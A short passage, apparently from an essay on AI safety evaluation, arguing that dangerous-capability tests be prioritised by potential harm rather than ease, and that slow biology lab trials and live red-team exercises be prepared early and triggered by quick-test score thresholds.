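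Which capabilities get attention first should depend mainly on how much harm they could do and how uncertain people are about them, rather than on how easy they are to test. Biological misuse is hard to measure, but it could kill far more people than most software attacks. If developers tested the easiest capabilities first, they would learn most about hacking and least about some of the worst possible outcomes.

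Slow tests also need to start earlier. A developer that waits until a model looks dangerous on a written biology test before organizing a laboratory trial will get the results long after the model's release. It could recruit participants and agree on the tasks in advance, then start the trial when a model's score on a quick test reaches a set level well below the one considered dangerous. The same approach would work for long operations against defenders. A high score on a simulated network could trigger a trial against a live team, with experts directing the model in some attempts and the model working alone in others.
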